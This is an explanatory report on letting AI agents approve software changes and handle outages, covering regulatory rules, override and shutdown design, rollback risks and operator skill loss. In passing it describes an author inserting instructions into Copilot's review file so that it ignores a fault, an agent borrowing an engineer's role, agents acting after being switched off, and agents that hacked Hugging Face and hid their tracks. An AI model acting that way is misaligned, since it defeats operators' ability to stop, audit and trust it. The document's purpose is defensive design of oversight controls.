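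NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue that US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt voluntarily. Its basic rule on separation of duties lets an organisation divide work between different people or roles, and is meant to prevent one person from abusing their access alone. It also advises that the people who manage access should not manage audits. By the same logic, an AI that approves changes shouldn't control the logs that people use to check it.

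An optional control in the catalogue, called dual authorisation, goes further by requiring two qualified individuals to approve and carry out a change, with both accountable for it. A model might have the necessary skill, but an organisation can't hold it accountable, so it can't be one of the two. NIST also suggests rotating these duties among different people to make collusion harder, which rotating copies of the same model would not do.

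The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, unrelated to the research programme with the same abbreviation) covers banks and other financial companies. Its detailed rules, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, apply to all changes to software, hardware and security settings. The function that approves a change must be independent of those that request it and carry it out. This is to avoid conflicts of interest, according to the explanation reprinted in Springlex's *Article 17 ICT change management* (2024), which also warns that changes of any size carry risk. A bank therefore can't simply exempt small changes from approval. Even the simplified rules for some smaller companies, in Springlex's *Article 38 ICT project and change management* (2024), require approval for every change.

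The same rules require a way to abandon or reverse a failed change. They allow approval after the fact for emergency changes, which suggests that a bank couldn't rely on it for routine ones. Companies must also be able to identify who did what at all times, which would be difficult if an agent borrowed an engineer's role, as Kiro apparently did. *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, tells companies to assess the risks of new technologies such as AI as part of change management.

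The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or supplying electricity, gas or water. An AI that approves changes to an online shop probably isn't high-risk, but one that approves changes to a power grid's control software might be. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, but not that they confirm every decision. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces.

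### Whether a model can be the independent approver

Whether an AI could approve a change depends on which rule applies. A model can't satisfy NIST's dual authorisation or the strictest level of SLSA's *Source*, an industry standard for protecting source code. That level requires two "trusted persons" to agree to a change, and the standard defines a trusted person as a human. An organisation may grant a "trusted robot" a permanent exception, but then the change goes through without two-person review.

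The EU's financial rules are less restrictive, because they require independent functions but don't explicitly require human approval. A bank could argue that a model run by a separate team qualifies. That would be harder to argue if the people requesting changes could also alter the model's instructions.

That could easily happen with GitHub's Copilot. According to GitHub, it reads its reviewing instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. An author could therefore submit a fault and, in the same pull request, add an instruction to ignore that kind of fault. Under SLSA, a robot counts as trusted only if no single person can influence its identity or code, and an approver that takes instructions from the author arguably fails that test. Administrators can reduce the risk by using the file-path setting to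 exclude instruction files from Copilot.

Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes a safer way to choose human reviewers. The tool reads the list of code owners from the existing branch, which the proposed change can't alter.

Using the same product to write and approve a change also weakens independence. Copilot's reviewer already gives Copilot's coding agent what GitHub calls a "second opinion", and since August 2026 it has also been able to handle automatic review requests on pull requests written by bots (GitHub, 2026). If a company let the reviewer's approval count on those pull requests too, one product would both write and approve the change. The approval of the engineer who asked for the change still wouldn't count, which would exclude the person with a conflict of interest, but the two AI systems might miss the same problems.

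NIST sets a stricter test of independence for filters on data passing between secure networks. Two filters count as independent only if they use different code and supporting libraries and run as separate processes. Two approvers built on the same model would fail a comparable test, even with separate accounts and different instructions.

A bank that doesn't want to argue with its regulator over whether a model counts as an approver can still use one to screen changes. The model could reject changes or send them back, and a named person outside the requesting team would approve the ones that pass. This saves less time than full AI approval, and the person may come to trust the model too much. For narrow, repetitive changes, the person could instead approve the whole class once, along with its limits and the fixed rules that enforce them, if the regulator or auditor accepts that as approval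 of each change.

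## How people stop, reverse and replace an AI approver

If an AI approves 1,000 changes an hour and one in 10,000 of them is harmful, it approves a harmful change every ten hours on average. People therefore need ways to overrule it, and these must work even when the AI, the network or the login system is broken.

### Four kinds of override

An engineer can reject one change before it lands, or undo one that has already landed. If the approver keeps making mistakes, somebody has to suspend it so that it approves nothing more. The most drastic override stops every agent acting on the system, including agents that write changes or repair faults but never approve anything. A company could divide up these powers as follows:

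| Override | Who may use it | What it must not depend on | How fast it must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one change | Any engineer whose system it affects | The approver's agreement | Before the change lands |
| Undo an approved change | The engineer on call | The approver, or anything the change could have broken | Usually within minutes, before the harm becomes permanent |
| Suspend the approver | Any engineer on call | The approver's servers, model or permissions | About a minute |
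| Stop every agent | The person leading the response, or a named deputy | The agents' cooperation, the normal network or the normal login system | Seconds |

Stopping the approver should be easier than restarting it. A needless suspension mostly causes delay, so one person should be able to suspend the approver without asking anybody. Restarting it should take two people, because the fault may still be there.

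Stopping every agent needs more care because one may be halfway through a job. If an agent is moving customer records between two databases, cutting it off could leave some records in both. A company could build a gentle stop, which lets each agent finish its current step, and a hard stop, which cuts off all access at once.

Suspending an agent does not always stop work it has already started. Customers using Microsoft's agent for responding to incidents in its Azure cloud can turn off the plan that sends incidents to it, but investigations the plan has already started continue to completion. This is harmless if the investigations only read data. An agent with permission to act on its own, however, could presumably keep making changes after somebody thought they had turned it off.

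People should usually suspend the approver before undoing a change it allowed. If they undo the change while the agents are still running, an agent may treat the missing change as a fault and submit it again, and the approver will probably allow it again.

Some changes will happen too fast for anyone to reject. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) quotes the president of NeuBird, which sells such agents, saying its product can help roll out a security patch in "milliseconds to seconds", within limits set by the customer. At that speed, a person can only decide beforehand which patches may go out.

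### Whether stopping a model requires its cooperation

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the models it builds. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the code would require these models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to consider any violation a failure. Under this code, an AI approver that evaded shutdown to keep a service running would have failed, however well the service ran. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft and planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year, to guide development from 2027.

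In October Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told companies to assume that a model is compromised and to contain it from the start. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) wrote that an authorised person should always be able to pause the model or shut it down mid-task. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, explains that Nadella doesn't consider models malicious but compares them to powerful employees, who can make mistakes or fall victim to an attacker, and whose access companies already limit and log.

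Nadella's approach is more useful for an approver. Training may make a model more likely to accept a shutdown, but it can't guarantee this, and even a model that would accept one keeps running if the command can't reach it. The draft code also covers only Microsoft's own models, whereas a company can put external controls around any model. Training still has some value, because an agent is less likely to find a gap in a control if it isn't looking for one.

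Nadella bases the controls on a security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. An AI approver shouldn't be able to change its own off switch or approve anyone else's change to it.

### What the overrides should run on

Facebook's engineers lost both their normal and their backup access in 2021, and operators could lose access to an AI approver's off switch in the same way. The switch needs its own network route, and the people who use it need emergency accounts that work without the main login system.

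Agents need their own identities. The surest way to stop an agent is to cancel its credentials, because production systems will then reject its commands. But if an agent uses an engineer's role, as Kiro apparently did at AWS, cancelling the role also locks out the engineer. Cancellation can also be slow, because many systems issue temporary credentials that work until they expire. An agent whose credentials have an hour left could continue for that hour unless production systems check for cancellation at every command.

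Engineers should build the off switch before they release the approver, and measure how long the switch takes to work. Google had built an off switch for its new quota checks, but in June 2025 it took about 40 minutes to work everywhere.

Once the approver is off, most changes will have to wait while people approve repairs and other urgent work, because holding changes is usually safer than letting them through unchecked. Fixed rules could continue to approve the simplest changes. If the trouble began with an update to the approver's model or instructions, the company could return to the earlier version, but this wouldn't help if the earlier version had the same fault.

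People also need a reliable record of what the approver let through. Nadella wants every meaningful action by a model to leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read. Production systems should log each change themselves, in a store that the approver can't edit. An approver's own log might be incomplete because the approver crashed or because it hid changes. Reuters reports that the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 sometimes tried to cover their tracks.

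Emergency access needs practice as well. Cloudflare uses automation to keep its emergency routes working, and ran exercises with small teams before its large drill in April 2026. A drill should also take away the tools people are used to. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that operators who have practised with computer displays may struggle if they lose them in an emergency. She thought it sensible to wire the most important readings directly to the control room. For an AI approver, the equivalent drill would be to practise without the agents' summaries.

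### What a cap or a delay achieves

Suppose an AI approves 1,000 changes an hour, roughly the pace of RADAR's busiest day, and people notice a harmful change 30 minutes after it lands. By then, 500 more changes have landed. If the off switch takes another 15 minutes to work, the total rises to 750.

The table shows how many more changes land after a harmful one before people find it, assuming that the off switch works immediately. A cap reduces this number in direct proportion. A delay between approval and landing helps only if somebody can find the fault without seeing its effects in production, for instance by running a slow test.

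| Arrangement | People notice its effects 30 minutes after it lands | A test finds it 30 minutes after approval |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 500 | 500 |
| Cap of 100 changes an hour | 50 | 50 |
| Delay of 10 minutes | 500 | 333 |
| Delay of 30 minutes | 500 | None, and the harmful change doesn't land either |

The delay makes no difference in the first column because the changes approved just after the harmful one are already in the queue and land after it at the usual rate. A 30-minute delay also leaves 500 approved changes waiting when people suspend the approver, and they will all land unless the off switch also freezes the queue.

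If a company makes 1,000 changes an hour, a company-wide cap of 100 would force 900 of them to wait or go to a person. A cap on each service would hold back fewer. If the changes are spread evenly over 100 services, a cap of 10 an hour per service delays none of them, and only 5 more changes land on the affected service in half an hour. This cap would also block most of the edits if an agent suddenly submitted 200 to one service.

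But a cap per service doesn't help much if the fault is in the approver itself, because all 500 later changes are then suspect. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 83 hours, compared with about 8 hours under the company-wide cap.

### Why undoing a change can fail

A harmful change becomes harder to remove as more changes that depend on it are made. Suppose the harmful change renames a field in a database, and a later change makes the billing program use the new name. Undoing only the first change would break billing. Engineers would have to undo both changes, or leave both in place and write a repair, which would also need approval.

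If 1 in 100 later changes relies on the harmful one, the chance that at least one of 500 does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. The chance is 39% with 50 later changes and 5% with 5.

Staged rollouts don't remove this problem, because they can overlap. In one week in spring 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of the software that runs its customers' programs, and they often overlapped with the releases before and after them. When a fault appears late in one release, later releases may therefore have already started.

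Deleted data is a bigger problem, because it has to be restored from a backup that may be out of date. Suppose a change deletes a column of customers' addresses at noon, and the last backup dates from midnight. Restoring the whole database would lose the morning's orders. Restoring only the addresses would keep the orders but lose any address that a customer added or corrected that morning. A rollback also can't recall payments or e-mails that a faulty change has already sent.

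A company can avoid much of this by splitting a column's deletion into two changes. The first hides the column from every program, and the second deletes it a few weeks later if nothing has failed. Engineers can easily undo the first, so an AI could approve it and leave the second to a person.

### Whether agents should respond to outages first

In August 2026 Boris Tane and Lorin Hochstein disagreed about whether an engineer should still be the first to respond when an alarm fires. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that companies designed their alarms to ration human attention. Because waking an engineer is disruptive, teams ignore small warning signs, such as a gradual 3% rise in response times. He thinks agents could investigate thousands of these signs, close false alarms, fix what they can and call a person only when they are stuck, with the evidence already assembled.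 Tane is building a company, Polylane, on this idea.

He advises a team to start cautiously with its noisiest alarm, giving an agent read-only access and having it post a diagnosis before any engineer looks. After two weeks, the team counts how often its engineers concluded anything that the agent hadn't. This test is useful and takes little effort, but two weeks of a noisy alarm will probably contain no serious outage, so it can't show how the agent would behave in one.

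Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, agrees that agents will fix many incidents. But he predicts that they will one day meet a fault too complex for them and make it worse by trying to repair it. People will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did to it, perhaps while fighting agents that are still making changes. He reasons that a system must be more complex to control more situations, and that this makes its failures harder to understand. He also points to the Hugging Face hack, in which agents pursued their goals in ways no human colleague would have. He gives no example of agents worsening an outage in the way he predicts.

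An agent that is confident in a wrong diagnosis has no reason to call anyone, so it has to recognise that it is stuck before it will ask for help. Tane assumes that agents can do this, but Palcuie's experience at Anthropic gives some reason for doubt, since Claude repeatedly mistook a lost cache for a shortage of servers.

The two proposals differ less in practice than they seem to. Tane wants most investigations to end in a pull request that a person accepts or rejects, and an agent can't do much damage while it waits for an answer. But he also allows for automatic fixes. If a company lets an AI approve the pull requests too, no person acts between the diagnosis and the repair, which is the arrangement that worries Hochstein.

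Hochstein had raised a related problem in February, in Surfing Complexity's *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (2026). Companies were building agents to act as individual responders, but he knew of none that coordinated the people and agents working on an outage. NeuBird has since released an agent that leads the response and brings in people for their judgement. Hochstein considers it essential that a coordinator can tell when other responders are struggling, and Stevens gives no evidence on whether NeuBird's agent can.

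### Whether people could still take over

The best-known reason to expect trouble when people take over comes from Bainbridge, who wrote about operators supervising automated industrial plants long before AI agents existed. She argued that skills decline without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. When that operator has to step in, something is probably wrong with the plant, and the work requires more skill than usual.

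A person also needs time to learn what the system is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. If an approver kept approving 1,000 changes an hour, 250 to 500 changes would go through while an engineer spent that long catching up. The engineer should therefore be able to suspend the approver before understanding the fault.

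Bainbridge also warned that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if a program leaks memory, an agent might restart it once a day, then once an hour, and call an engineer only when restarting no longer helps. By then, the fault would have been getting worse for weeks.

Tane's arrangement would also leave engineers with much less practice. Suppose six engineers handle 120 incidents a year, or 20 each. If agents resolve 95% of them, each engineer is left with one a year that the agents couldn't solve. Tane could fairly reply that dismissing false alarms teaches people very little, but Bainbridge thought operators who dealt with frequent alarms gained a lot of experience of controlling the process.

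If AI also approves the changes, engineers will know less about the code they have to repair. Bird (2026), writing for PagerDuty, which sells on-call software, imagines an engineer in 2027 who is woken at night because an agent has failed to fix code that no human has read.

This evidence supports Hochstein's concern about the takeover, but it doesn't show how likely the outage he describes is. Bainbridge drew on studies of operators and of attention but didn't measure how fast skills decline. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the problems persisted and that cloud computing had added new ones, but it relied on published cases, so it couldn't determine how widespread the problems were. The Register's *Fixing Claude with Claude* reports that Palcuie also fears engineers will lose skills if they rely on AI too much, but that is one experienced engineer's warning,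 not a measurement.

Norman is more hopeful in *The "Problem" of Automation*, where he blames people's difficulties on poor feedback and not on automation itself. He argues that automatic equipment works well under normal conditions but gives people too little information about what it is doing, so they struggle when it reaches its limits. If he is right, agents could respond first with much less risk, provided that they kept a running list of what they had seen and tried. This wouldn't keep engineers' skills from fading, but it would help them understand the situation faster.

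As a remedy, Bainbridge suggested that operators practice, either by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or by training on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies. She also thought the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. A company could have engineers solve one incident in ten without an agent, though some repairs would be slower.

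Hochstein fears that people will have to fight the agents. A more direct remedy is a fixed rule outside the agent that could, for example, withdraw its permission to make changes and call an engineer after two failed repairs. LeadDev similarly recommends that companies plan from the first day how people will take over from agents, and that they begin with agents that only advise.

With such a rule and regular practice, it seems reasonable to let agents respond first where a mistake mainly delays a company's own developers, as with Anthropic's build and test systems. On a backbone network, an agent should diagnose the fault but leave the repair to a person, because even one failed repair could cut off the engineers who have to take over.
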